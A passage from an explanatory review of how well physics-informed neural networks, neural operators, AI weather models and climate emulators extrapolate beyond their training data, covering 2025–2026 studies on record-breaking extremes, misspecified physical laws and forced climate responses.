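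Larger tests were less encouraging. In *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, Shikhman (2026) trained 750 networks of three designs on five equations, then tested them under changed conditions. The Fourier neural operator was the most accurate design on all five equations under familiar conditions, but often not under new ones. On an equation used to price financial options, the design with the worst initial accuracy held up best when volatility or the type of contract changed. Parameters outside the training range were hard for every design on one equation but caused only mild trouble on another.

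Long predictions were a common weakness. These models usually predict one short step and use the result as input for the next, so small errors can build up. Shikhman shows that if each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies existing errors by at most L, the error after m steps is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(m−1)). With ε = 0.001 and 50 steps, the bound is 0.05 if L = 1 but about 1.16 if L = 1.1.

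*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five foundation-model designs on eight systems. Each model received five frames of a simulation and predicted the next ten. Unfamiliar starting patterns raised the error only to a median of 1.3 times its level under training conditions. Unfamiliar time gaps between frames raised it to a median of 1.9 times and a mean of 4.8 times, and to about nine times for waves. The law had not changed, because the researchers had only sampled the simulations faster or slower. A model that had learned the law could in principle have worked out the new gap from the five frames.

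The usual ways of improving a model did not reliably help. With the amount of data held fixed, a more complex mix of training cases reduced the error at unfamiliar time gaps only from 0.436 to 0.424. Pretraining increased the error in 37.5% of the combinations of design and system, and a larger model did worse than the smallest one in a quarter of comparisons.

Models have come to cover many more systems since Fesser and colleagues' study, but accuracy inside the training range is still a poor guide to accuracy outside it. Methods that use known structure during training or prediction have made clearer progress. *Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting* (2026) takes operators trained on different systems and searches for a combination that approximates a new one. This can work because some physical processes combine by simple rules. For example, two short steps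 of diffusion have the same effect as one step with twice the diffusion coefficient. The method improved predictions for unseen parameters without retraining and also recovered those parameters' values.

In *Solver-as-Teacher*, Wei, Li and Thuerey (2026) instead use the equation during training. Their model runs forward from its own predictions, and a numerical solver calculates what should have happened next from each state it reaches. This method gave the lowest average error on each of seven tests with unseen physical parameters. For one chaotic system in three dimensions, the error fell from 2.68 with standard training to 0.19. Most of that gain came from training on long runs, which reached 0.20 even without the solver's corrections. For a turbulent flow in two dimensions, the full method reduced the error only from 2.45 to 2.27.

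### Penalties and constraints that hold by construction

The residual in a PINN is a penalty, which discourages violations of the law but still allows them. In Wei, Li and Thuerey's experiments, a method based on such penalties cut one model's error on the turbulent flow from 1.43 to 0.84 but raised another's from 0.23 to 0.37.

A designer can instead build a model that cannot violate the law. For the decay equation, the designer could define the candidate solution as 1 + t·N(t), which equals 1 at t = 0 whatever the network N outputs. The loss then needs no weighted term for the initial condition.

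Designers can build in conservation of energy in a similar way. Let q be the angle of a pendulum and p its momentum. The network does not predict the motion directly. It outputs one number, the energy H(q, p), and the model computes the motion from two equations of classical mechanics, q' = ∂H/∂p and p' = −∂H/∂q. The energy then changes at the rate

(∂H/∂q)q' + (∂H/∂p)p' = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

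Apart from small numerical errors, energy stays constant for any network weights, even far outside the training data.

But the model may conserve the wrong energy. In suitable units, a pendulum's energy is p²/2 + 1 − cos q. For small swings this is almost the same as p²/2 + q²/2, so a network trained on small swings could learn the second formula. If someone then releases the pendulum from 90 degrees, each swing takes about 18% longer than the model predicts, even though the model's energy stays constant. The constraint can also be false, since a real pendulum loses energy to friction and eventually stops, while the model's pendulum swings forever.

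Experiments suggest that general constraints help somewhat and that specific knowledge helps more. *LaWM* (2026) builds the principle of least action, from which physicists derive equations of motion, into a model that learns from real video. The researchers trained the model on one range of a quantity, such as the length of a pendulum, and tested it outside that range. When every model used the same object tracking, LaWM was the most accurate on four of five tests, but by at most 0.006. A competing model with built-in mechanics did badly on two of the tests, so physical structure alone did not ensure good extrapolation.

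*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) tests more specific knowledge, namely how electric charge enters the law of motion. When the designers supplied this, a model trained at a charge of 1 predicted motion at charges of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 as accurately as a model trained at both 1 and 1.5. When the designers left out a parameter's role, the model failed at new values of that parameter, but a version that included the role succeeded.

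### Whether a model can learn the law from data alone

Designers can build a law into a model only if somebody already knows the law. Astronomers had to work out the law behind planetary orbits from observations. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which predicted the planets' positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Newton's law also covers situations that ellipses do not, such as a planet pulled by two stars.

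*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network would make the same step. The researchers trained a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions of positions in new solar systems scored above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

To see which pattern the model would continue on new tasks, the researchers then created 100 small datasets, each based on a simple function of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, and trained the model a little further on each. A model that relied on these quantities should give similar answers for two systems when the quantities are similar. This one often gave similar answers for very different systems and different answers for very similar ones.

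A more direct test used forces. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on the correct forces, then used software to search for the formula that best described its force predictions. In Newton's formula, force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One contained only the cosine of a cosine of one mass and left out distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time, so the search method did not cause the failures.

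Some networks can find the law. Vafa and colleagues point to earlier work by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in. The open question was how much physics a designer needs to supply.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) answered that three fairly general assumptions are enough in a simplified version of the problem. The first is that space is smooth. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, which made distances hard to compute. Liu and colleagues found that using fewer bins helped and that continuous coordinates avoided the problem.

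Continuous coordinates let small errors build up when the network used its own predictions as input, and simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. To build in the second assumption, stability, the researchers added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to correct small errors.

Even then, the network represented orbits as Kepler did, as ellipses. When it could use 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with a score of 0.998, but encoded the force less well, with a score of about 0.9. The third assumption, that only the immediate past matters, reversed this. When the network could use only two past positions, the score for force rose to 0.999 and the score for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

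Newton's mechanics explains why two positions are enough. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network with only two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse reliably if the positions are noisy, but it can predict well if it computes the acceleration. The restriction is therefore a piece of physical knowledge in its own right, since it reflects the fact that mechanics needs only position and velocity. It is much weaker than building in the law of gravitation, but someone had to know that it was appropriate.

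Liu and colleagues also found that the network with the longer memory made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A modeller who chose between the two networks by their accuracy on familiar orbits would have picked the one without Newton's force. Liu and colleagues speculate that the other network would do better in new conditions. Their evidence for the force is also indirect. They looked for a quantity they already knew and could read it from the network's activity, but this does not by itself show how the network uses it.

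### When the built-in law is incomplete or wrong

If a small source adds charge at a constant rate of 0.02 in the earlier decay example, the true equation becomes u' = −u + 0.02. At t = 1, the solution is 0.381 instead of 0.368, a difference that measurement noise could easily hide. At t = 5, it is 0.027 instead of 0.0067. A PINN that enforces u' = −u all the way to t = 5 would satisfy its equation almost perfectly but give an answer about four times too small.

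McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, show that the training loss can fail to reveal a wrong physical parameter. They studied fluid in a box with a sliding lid and deliberately gave the networks the wrong viscosity. Viscosity errors of 5% to 100% changed the predicted flow by 26% to 71%. Yet after a typical amount of training, the loss was between 0.0071 and 0.0089, compared with 0.0088 for networks with the correct viscosity. The loss measures how well a network satisfies the equation it was given, and a network can satisfy a wrong equation just as easily as the right one.

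They also offer a partial check on the documented value. If a network should satisfy u' = −ku, one can calculate the k that best fits its output N, −Σ(N'N)/ΣN², and compare it with the documented k. For the fluid in the box, the same method gave values of 149 to 152 when the true flow parameter was 150 but the documentation said 100. On Burgers' equation, it detected every error of 2% and raised a false alarm for 3 of 300 correct networks. The check can catch a typing error or a mix-up of units, but it can't show whether the documented value is right for the real system, because it uses no observations of that system.

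Where observations exist, they can expose a wrong law. *On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data* (2026) describes a "consistency barrier", a level below which the loss cannot fall when the data and the equation disagree. A loss that stays high can therefore be a sign of a wrong law, although noisy data or poor training can also keep it high. In *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification*, Ma, Boullé and colleagues (2026) train a second network to represent the missing part of the equation. In the decay example, this network would learn the extra 0.02 from measurements. The method substantially reduced errors on four test problems, including fluid flow and the stretching of elastic materials.

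The correction is also a learned pattern, so expecting it to hold outside the observed conditions requires a separate reason. Hybrid climate models have the same problem. Suppose the source of charge switches on only at t = 2, and all the measurements come from before t = 1. The data and the equation would agree perfectly, and the second network would correctly learn that no correction is needed. The model would then predict 0.0067 at t = 5, while the true value would be about 0.026.

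## Forecasting weather that breaks records

Weather forecasting is a large practical test of whether built-in physics works better than patterns learned from data. A *numerical weather model* divides the atmosphere into grid cells and solves the equations for air, heat and moisture step by step. An *AI weather model* is usually a neural network that has learned from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes over the next few hours. To forecast further ahead, it uses each output as the next input. Most were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model. On standard measures of accuracy, the best AI models now match or beat the leading numerical ones, and they run far faster.

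Records are a harder test for AI models because a network has no local examples beyond the record to learn from, while the equations of a physical model still apply at record temperatures. In spring 2026, the evidence suggested that AI models fail at forecasting records. Two studies in October found largely different results for a newer kind of AI model.

### The case for failure

One way to test whether a model can extrapolate is to remove the extremes from its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers removed every sample from 1979 to 2015 in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of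 the data, including nearly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the five-step hurricane scale. For a control dataset, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each dataset and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from later years.

The networks trained on strong storms forecast such storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of their forecasts fell below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5. The networks trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken at first, and their forecast pressures stayed above 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm that was already stronger than any in training, these networks predicted that it would weaken towards the range they were trained on. Ordinary tests did not reveal this problem, because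 these networks did as well as the others on everyday weather, weak cyclones and storm tracks.

The reduced training data still contained pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. These didn't help, apparently because such storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air masses, whereas tropical cyclones run on heat from condensing water vapour. Strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help. Networks whose training data lacked strong storms only in the western Pacific, or only in the North Atlantic, forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms there, though less accurately than networks trained on the full data.

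Sun and colleagues also checked whether physical inconsistency caused the failure. In a real cyclone, the inward push of air pressure roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating air. The forecast storms departed from this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, but the departure was about as large for networks trained on the full data as for those trained without strong storms. Enforcing the balance might therefore not have fixed the failure.

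#### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

The idea for this experiment came from a real storm that seems at first to contradict its result. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth, and that one station in the country recorded 259.5 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, examined how two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, forecast the storm. In ERA5, the area around Dubai received an average of 60 mm in 12 hours, nearly twice the training data's maximum of 33 mm. GraphCast predicted 55 mm five days ahead.

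According to the researchers, a model could do this either by extrapolating from weaker storms around Dubai or by applying what it had learned from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere, which they call *translocation*. The training data contained many such storms across the northern mid-latitudes, with up to 126 mm of rain in 12 hours, so the model had trained on storms comparable to Dubai's even though the storm was unprecedented there.

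The researchers tested for extrapolation on the five heaviest storms of this type in the test years, which brought 90 to 100 mm. GraphCast predicted maxima of only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included even heavier ones. Since it fell short within its training range, there is little reason to expect it to succeed beyond that range. The evidence for translocation is less direct. Retraining GraphCast without the other storms would have cost too much, so the researchers showed that its Dubai forecast responded to conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. This makes it plausible that GraphCast learned from distant storms, but does not prove that it did.

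FuXi predicted about 25 mm five days ahead, less than the old local maximum, and 44 mm one day ahead. A cap set by the training data would not explain the difference, because it would have applied to both forecasts. The researchers attribute most of the five-day shortfall to blurring, FuXi's tendency to smooth out small, intense features as it forecasts further ahead.

#### The test on thousands of records

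Single events can mislead, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) assembled a large set of records in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They took the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 for every land cell on a global grid and each month of the year. Weather in 2020 broke these records in 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave can account for many of these cases because it covers many cells.

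Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, with HRES, the high-resolution physical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models were mostly more accurate over all days, but HRES was more accurate on the record cases at nearly every lead time, which is how far ahead a forecast looks. The AI models also predicted too few records, and their forecasts fell short by an amount that grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. The researchers interpreted this pattern as a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data.

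They expected newer AI models that forecast probabilities to have similar trouble, since these learn from the same data. In May, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) quoted their co-author Sebastian Engelke as saying that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. A month later, *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reported that the team had begun testing probabilistic models.

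### Why an average forecast misses records

GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather each give a single forecast, and models of this kind usually learn by minimising squared error. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be 39 °C if clouds arrive and 43 °C if they don't, with equal chances, and the local record is 42 °C. A forecast of 41 is off by 2 degrees either way, so its average squared error is 4. A forecast of 43 is right half the time and off by 4 degrees the other half, so its average squared error is 8. The best forecast by this measure is 41, the average of the two outcomes, even though the temperature will not be 41. That forecast is below the record, although there is a 50% chance that the record will be broken.

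This affects rain and wind more because they vary over short distances. If a storm could pass over any of several towns, the average of the possibilities is weak rain over all of them. This averaging is one cause of FuXi's blurring. HRES is a single run of a physical model, so it produces one definite storm, which may be in the wrong place.

A second problem comes from selecting only the days that turned out extreme. Suppose a day's departure from normal temperature is the sum of a predictable part and noise, which are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero with equal variances. The ideal average forecast equals the predictable part, because nobody can forecast the noise. The two parts are interchangeable, so on days when the departure was 4 degrees, each contributed 2 degrees on average, and the ideal forecast averaged 2 degrees. On days when the departure was 6 degrees, it averaged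 3.

The shortfall therefore grows linearly from 2 degrees to 3, even though the forecaster has used all the available information and nothing caps the forecast. This happens because days with extreme outcomes are disproportionately days when the noise pushed the outcome up. If we group the days by forecast instead, the bias disappears, and outcomes average 3 on days with a forecast of 3.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove a more general version that does not assume bell curves. For a given state of knowledge, the outcomes above any threshold have a higher average than all the outcomes together, and raising the threshold never narrows the gap. A shortfall that grows with the record margin therefore does not by itself show that a model cannot extrapolate.

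Zhang and colleagues knew about this selection effect, which statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*, and ran two further checks. One also counted false alarms, and the other included only cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record. HRES performed better in both.

The selection effect also can't explain why HRES did better than the AI models. In the example above, one run of a perfect physical model would equal the predictable part plus its own noise. On days when the outcome was 4, that run would also average 2, because its noise is unrelated to the noise in the real weather. HRES may have fallen short by less because the AI models really are worse at predicting records, or because the comparison favoured HRES in some other way.

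### Scoring a whole range of outcomes

Probabilistic AI models avoid the first problem. They produce an *ensemble*, a set of several dozen forecasts, called members, for the same time. If half the members exceed 42 °C, the forecast gives a 50% chance of a record. Forecasters have long produced ensembles with physical models too, by running them many times from slightly different starting conditions.

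The standard measure for such forecasts is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and let y be the outcome. The score is

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz,

where 1(y ≤ z) equals 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. For each z, the term in the integral is the Brier score for the event "at most z", so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. Lower is better. To concentrate on records, Van Velthoven and colleagues start the integral at the old record, or at a chosen distance beyond it.

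In the cloud example, an ensemble with half its members at 39 and half at 43 has F(z) = 0.5 between those values. Whichever outcome occurs, F is wrong by 0.5 over 4 degrees, so the score is 0.5² × 4 = 1. A single forecast of 41 is wrong by 1 over 2 degrees, so it scores 1² × 2 = 2.

The version restricted to values above 42 gives the following results.

| Forecast | Score if it reaches 43 °C | Score if it reaches 39 °C | Average |
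|---|---|---|---|
| Half the members at 39, half at 43 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 41 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always 43 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The restricted score includes days that did not reach 43 °C, so in this example it penalizes a false alarm as much as a missed record, and the honest ensemble has the best average. Scoring only the days that reached 43 °C would make "always 43" look perfect.

### The replies of October 2026

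*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) applied such measures to temperatures over land in 2022. It compared two of Google's probabilistic models, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physical ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45% of the heat records exceeded the forecasts of every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for GenCast.

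These shares have the selection problem too, because a model that always exaggerated would miss no records. Scores that include every day are more convincing evidence. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% better than the physical ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. The AI models also predicted records about as often as they occurred. Records occurred 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted, but 1.48 times as often as the physical ensemble predicted.

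The physical ensemble did badly partly because its members' forecasts were too similar, so observations often fell outside their range. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every member had predicted both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI models gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

This fault has little to do with extrapolation, and forecasters can partly correct it. Wessel and colleagues adjusted the physical ensemble's average and spread at each location, using its errors from 2018 and 2019. The corrected ensemble missed only 9 to 16% of the records, about the same as WeatherNext 2. However, it predicted records too often, and its Brier score was only 14% better than the uncorrected ensemble's. The AI models therefore kept an advantage after this simple correction, but comparing miss rates of 39 to 45% with 9 to 17% overstates it.

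#### Further beyond the record

A record broken by a tenth of a degree is a weak test of extrapolation. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore measured how far each new record exceeded the old one, in units of the typical year-to-year variation in that month's extreme at that place. They tested four AI ensembles' forecasts for land areas in 2022, two to ten days ahead, and extended the comparison to cold and wind.

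Measured against ERA5, all four AI models beat the physical ensemble on heat and cold records at every lead time. Their restricted CRPS was 18 to 34% better for heat and 34 to 41% better for cold two days ahead, and 2 to 10% and 9 to 17% better ten days ahead. The gains for heat were larger when temperatures went further past the record. At two units past it, they were 55 to 62% in forecasts made two days ahead.

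The models did less well on wind. Three of them beat the physical ensemble at the record itself, but in forecasts ten days ahead, two of these, including WeatherNext 2, did slightly worse than the ensemble for winds far beyond the record. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, did worse than the ensemble on wind records throughout.

The growing advantage for heat is weaker evidence than it appears. It is calculated over all days, including the many without extremes, and only 28 cases in the whole year went more than two units beyond the heat record. The physical ensemble had predicted such cases about eight times too often, so the AI models gained a great deal by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases themselves, WeatherNext 2 had an 18% worse CRPS than the physical ensemble. Comparing only these cases favours models that overpredict extremes, so the result does not show that WeatherNext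 2 was worse overall, but the data contain little direct evidence that it predicted the most extreme heat. The evidence for cold is stronger. On the 203 cases more than two units beyond the cold record, WeatherNext 2 had about half the restricted CRPS of the physical ensemble.

#### Strong storms again

Results for tropical cyclones are also mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested probabilistic models on 178 cyclones. FGN (the research name for WeatherNext 2) forecast the storm's position better than the physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025. It also located the strongest winds better but underestimated their speed, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.

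Part of this weakness seems to come from the training data, because ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. FGN was trained further on more detailed ECMWF data, but its wind speeds remained close to those in ERA5. Better forecasts of position are also less surprising than better forecasts of strength would be, because large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds are not rare even when the storm is.

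### How much depends on the reference data

Nobody measures the temperature in every cell of a global grid, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction. They usually use ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis, a more detailed estimate of current conditions that HRES uses as its starting point. The two often disagree about extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

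Zhang and colleagues followed the convention of comparing each model with the data closest to its own: ERA5 for most AI models and the operational analysis for HRES. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the question with 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid and measured every model against both references. The table gives typical errors (root-mean-square errors) two days ahead for cases that were records in ERA5.

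| Model and type of record | Error against ERA5 | Error against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES, heat | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C |
| GraphCast, heat | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C |
| HRES, wind | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast, wind | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

If each model is compared with its own reference, HRES wins easily on heat, by 0.87 to 1.42. GraphCast wins if both are compared with ERA5, and HRES wins if both are compared with the operational analysis. The same reversals occur over all days, not only for records. HRES also won when Zhang and colleagues compared it with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, but they had used only the operational analysis, which favours HRES. For wind, HRES had the smaller error on observed records whichever reference the researchers used. The spring verdict is therefore better supported for the strength of record winds than for temperature.

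The newer results also depend on which reference the forecasts are scored against. Against the operational analysis, three of Van Velthoven and colleagues' four AI models generally did worse than the physical ensemble at the old heat record, though mostly better far beyond it. These three were trained only on ERA5. WeatherNext 2 was also trained on the operational analysis, and Wessel and colleagues found that it lost much of its advantage when they scored it against ERA5 instead, predicting record heat less well than the physical ensemble at some lead times.

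Weather stations offer a more independent check. At 5,778 stations, the two AI models that Wessel and colleagues tested again beat the physical ensemble. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 10% better at three days ahead and 19% better at three and a half. However, the difference in missed records was much smaller than before. Of the records measured at the stations, 62 to 63% lay above every member of the physical ensemble, and 50 to 52% lay above every member of the AI ensembles. Some of these misses may occur because grid cells about 25 kilometres wide smooth out local peaks.

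Both October studies cover only land and only 2022. One tests temperature alone, and the other adds wind but not rain. Their many thousands of cases come from far fewer separate heatwaves and storms, so a different year could change the results, especially for a single region. Neither study removed extremes from the training data, so neither repeats the cyclone experiment on a newer model. They do show that probabilistic models do not, in general, have the same failures as single-forecast models. For record heat and cold a few days ahead, the best probabilistic models are at least competitive with the leading physical ensemble and probably better. For extreme winds, the physical models still do better in some tests.

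### Why a new record is a mild form of novelty

A local record is a value outside the range previously observed for one variable in one place, usually for one month. A temperature of 40 °C was new to Britain in July 2022 but common in southern Spain. A global model's training data may therefore include many examples of very similar weather, and a day that breaks a local record may still fall within the range of that data.

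Most new records are also close to the old ones. Van Velthoven and colleagues found 5,129 cases of record heat in ERA5 for 2022, and 28 of them, about half a percent, exceeded the old record by more than two units. As the falling-ball example showed, models with very different assumptions can make similar predictions just beyond the data and very different ones further out.

The forecast also starts from a measurement of the new situation. Three days before a heatwave, the hot air mass, the dry soil and the winds that will carry the heat are often already present in the observations, so the model does not have to predict the heatwave from the records of past decades alone. It has to work out the next three days, which follow the same physical laws as every year in its training data. Observations show within days whether the forecast was right, and thousands of grid cells provide enough comparable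 cases to check calibration.

The experiment by Sun and colleagues removed one of these advantages by leaving no comparable storm anywhere in the training data. The model failed, even though the physics was unchanged and the forecasts began from observed conditions. It regained some of its skill when the training data included strong storms from another ocean. For the storms and rain in these studies, whether the training data includes similar events from elsewhere seems to matter more than whether an event breaks the local record. A warmer climate can leave fewer similar events to learn from, since it changes conditions everywhere at once.

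One possible remedy is to add simulated extremes to the training data. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used a weather model that lets software calculate how small changes in the starting conditions affect the outcome. They began with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and searched for small changes that would send it towards the east coast of the United States, which Hurricane Sandy hit in 2012. The simulated storm followed a path similar to Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They found similar cases for four other hurricanes. Such storms could give a network examples that are missing from the historical record, but what it learned from them would be only as reliable as the model that produced them.

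## Simulating a climate that has not yet existed

A climate projection for the end of the century estimates how the statistics of weather, such as average summer temperatures or the frequency of heavy rain, will change as greenhouse gases build up. Unlike a weather forecast, it has no measurements of the new conditions to start from, and its accuracy cannot be checked quickly. The *forced response* is the change caused by outside influences, as distinct from the climate's own fluctuations. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the historical record contains only one example of the slow forced response, in which the various outside influences changed together.

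Physical climate models calculate the forced response from equations, with approximations for clouds and other processes smaller than a grid cell. They need a lot of computing power, so researchers have built *emulators*, faster machine-learning models that reproduce either a physical simulation or the observed behaviour of the climate.

### Three kinds of emulator

Some emulators map emissions directly to climate. Their inputs are amounts of carbon dioxide, methane and other substances, and their output might be a map of average temperature for each month. They do not simulate individual weather events such as storms. Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026) note in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also uses "emulator" for simple climate models, which use simplified physical formulas and no machine learning.

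Other emulators step the atmosphere forward a few hours at a time, as AI weather models do, but continue for simulated decades. The climate is then the average of the simulated weather. ACE2, an emulator of this kind from the Allen Institute for AI, runs about 130 times faster than the physical model it imitates.

Hybrid models still solve some of the physical equations. Google's NeuralGCM, for example, solves those for the large-scale movement of air and uses a neural network only for processes too small for its grid to resolve.

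These designs extrapolate different things. An emissions-to-climate emulator has to extend the relation between greenhouse gases and temperature. An emulator like ACE2 has to predict how weather behaves in a warmer atmosphere, and small errors in each step can add up over decades. A hybrid's equations of motion remain valid in any climate, but its network still has to extrapolate.

### Why matching the present is not enough

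An emulator can reproduce today's climate statistics perfectly and still respond wrongly to a new external influence. Suppose a lake's temperature differs from normal by x. Each year a fraction a of last year's difference remains, and the weather adds random noise with variance 1 − a². The long-run variance of x is then 1 for any a, so lakes with a = 0.5 and a = 0.9 have the same spread of temperatures. If something then warms both lakes by an extra 0.1 °C every year, their average temperatures eventually rise by 0.1/(1 − a), which is 0.2 °C for a = 0.5 and 1 °C for a = 0.9.

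Here the order of the years would reveal the difference, because successive years are more alike when a = 0.9. In *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, Falasca (2026) shows that even this may not be enough. His argument uses linear response theory. Under a small push, the average change in variable k at time t is

δ⟨x_k(t)⟩ = Σ_j ∫₀ᵗ R_kj(s) f_j(t − s) ds,

where f_j is the push on variable j and R_kj(s) is the change in variable k at a time s after a brief unit nudge to variable j. An emulator with the right R will therefore respond correctly to any small push, however the push varies over time.

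Falasca tested this with a linear model and a neural model on an artificial system of three interacting variables, which he simulated for ten million steps. When the models had data on all three variables, the linear model reproduced how each variable's values were correlated over time, but it wrongly predicted that a push would leave the variance unchanged. The neural model reproduced both the long-run statistics and the responses to pushes.

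He then made two of the variables much faster than the third and hid them, just as fast, small-scale processes are often hidden in climate data. The best neural model for the remaining variable closely matched its long-run distribution, but the model's response to a nudge faded too slowly. Averaging the data over ten steps before training largely fixed this, though nothing in the long-run distribution had shown that averaging was necessary.

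Falasca also cites an experiment by Van Loon and colleagues with a version of ACE2 trained on ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather. They warmed the sea surface one region at a time and recorded how the planet's energy balance changed. The emulator got the size of these effects wrong. Later work by Wu and colleagues addressed this problem, but Falasca argues that it remains hard to build a general-purpose emulator that responds correctly to every kind of imposed change.

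### Eight models and a warmer ocean

The broadest comparison so far is *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026). Six research groups entered eight AI models, including NeuralGCM at two resolutions. The groups trained the models on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, except DLESyM, which used data from 1983 to mid-2016. Each model then simulated the atmosphere from late 1978 to 2024, so 2015 to 2024 served as a test period.

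The organisers supplied observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice throughout, so the models had to predict only how the atmosphere and land respond to ocean warming, not the warming itself.

The organisers did not allow carbon dioxide as an input because its concentration has risen so steadily that each value almost identifies a date. In 1997, for example, it was about 363 parts per million, so a network could learn to associate that number with the strong El Niño that began that year instead of learning how the gas traps heat. Henn and colleagues expected that the models could still learn some effects of greenhouse gases indirectly, because sea temperatures rose along with them.

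ACE2.1-ERA5, the version of ACE2 in the comparison, lacked carbon dioxide as an input and failed to capture the warming trend, which a similar version with that input had captured. Henn and colleagues think the missing input is the likely reason. The earlier success doesn't show that the network had learned how carbon dioxide affects the climate, since an input that only tracked time would also have helped it follow a steady trend.

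Most of the AI models had smaller average errors against ERA5 than GFDL-CM4, a conventional physical model. This comparison favours the AI models because they were trained on ERA5, while GFDL-CM4 was not tuned to match it. In the test period, most of the AI models were too cold, and three clearly underestimated the recent warming.

The organisers also asked for runs in which the sea surface was 2 °C or 4 °C warmer everywhere. Physical models and theory predict that the air over the ocean will warm about as much as the water and that land will warm more. Land has also warmed faster than the ocean in the historical record.

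| Model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to uniformly warmer seas |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (finer version) | Captured fairly well | Close to GFDL-CM4, with extra warming over land |
| DLESyM | Captured fairly well | Close to GFDL-CM4, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Captured fairly well | General warming, but nothing extra over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 | Understated | Too little warming over the ocean, and cooling over land |

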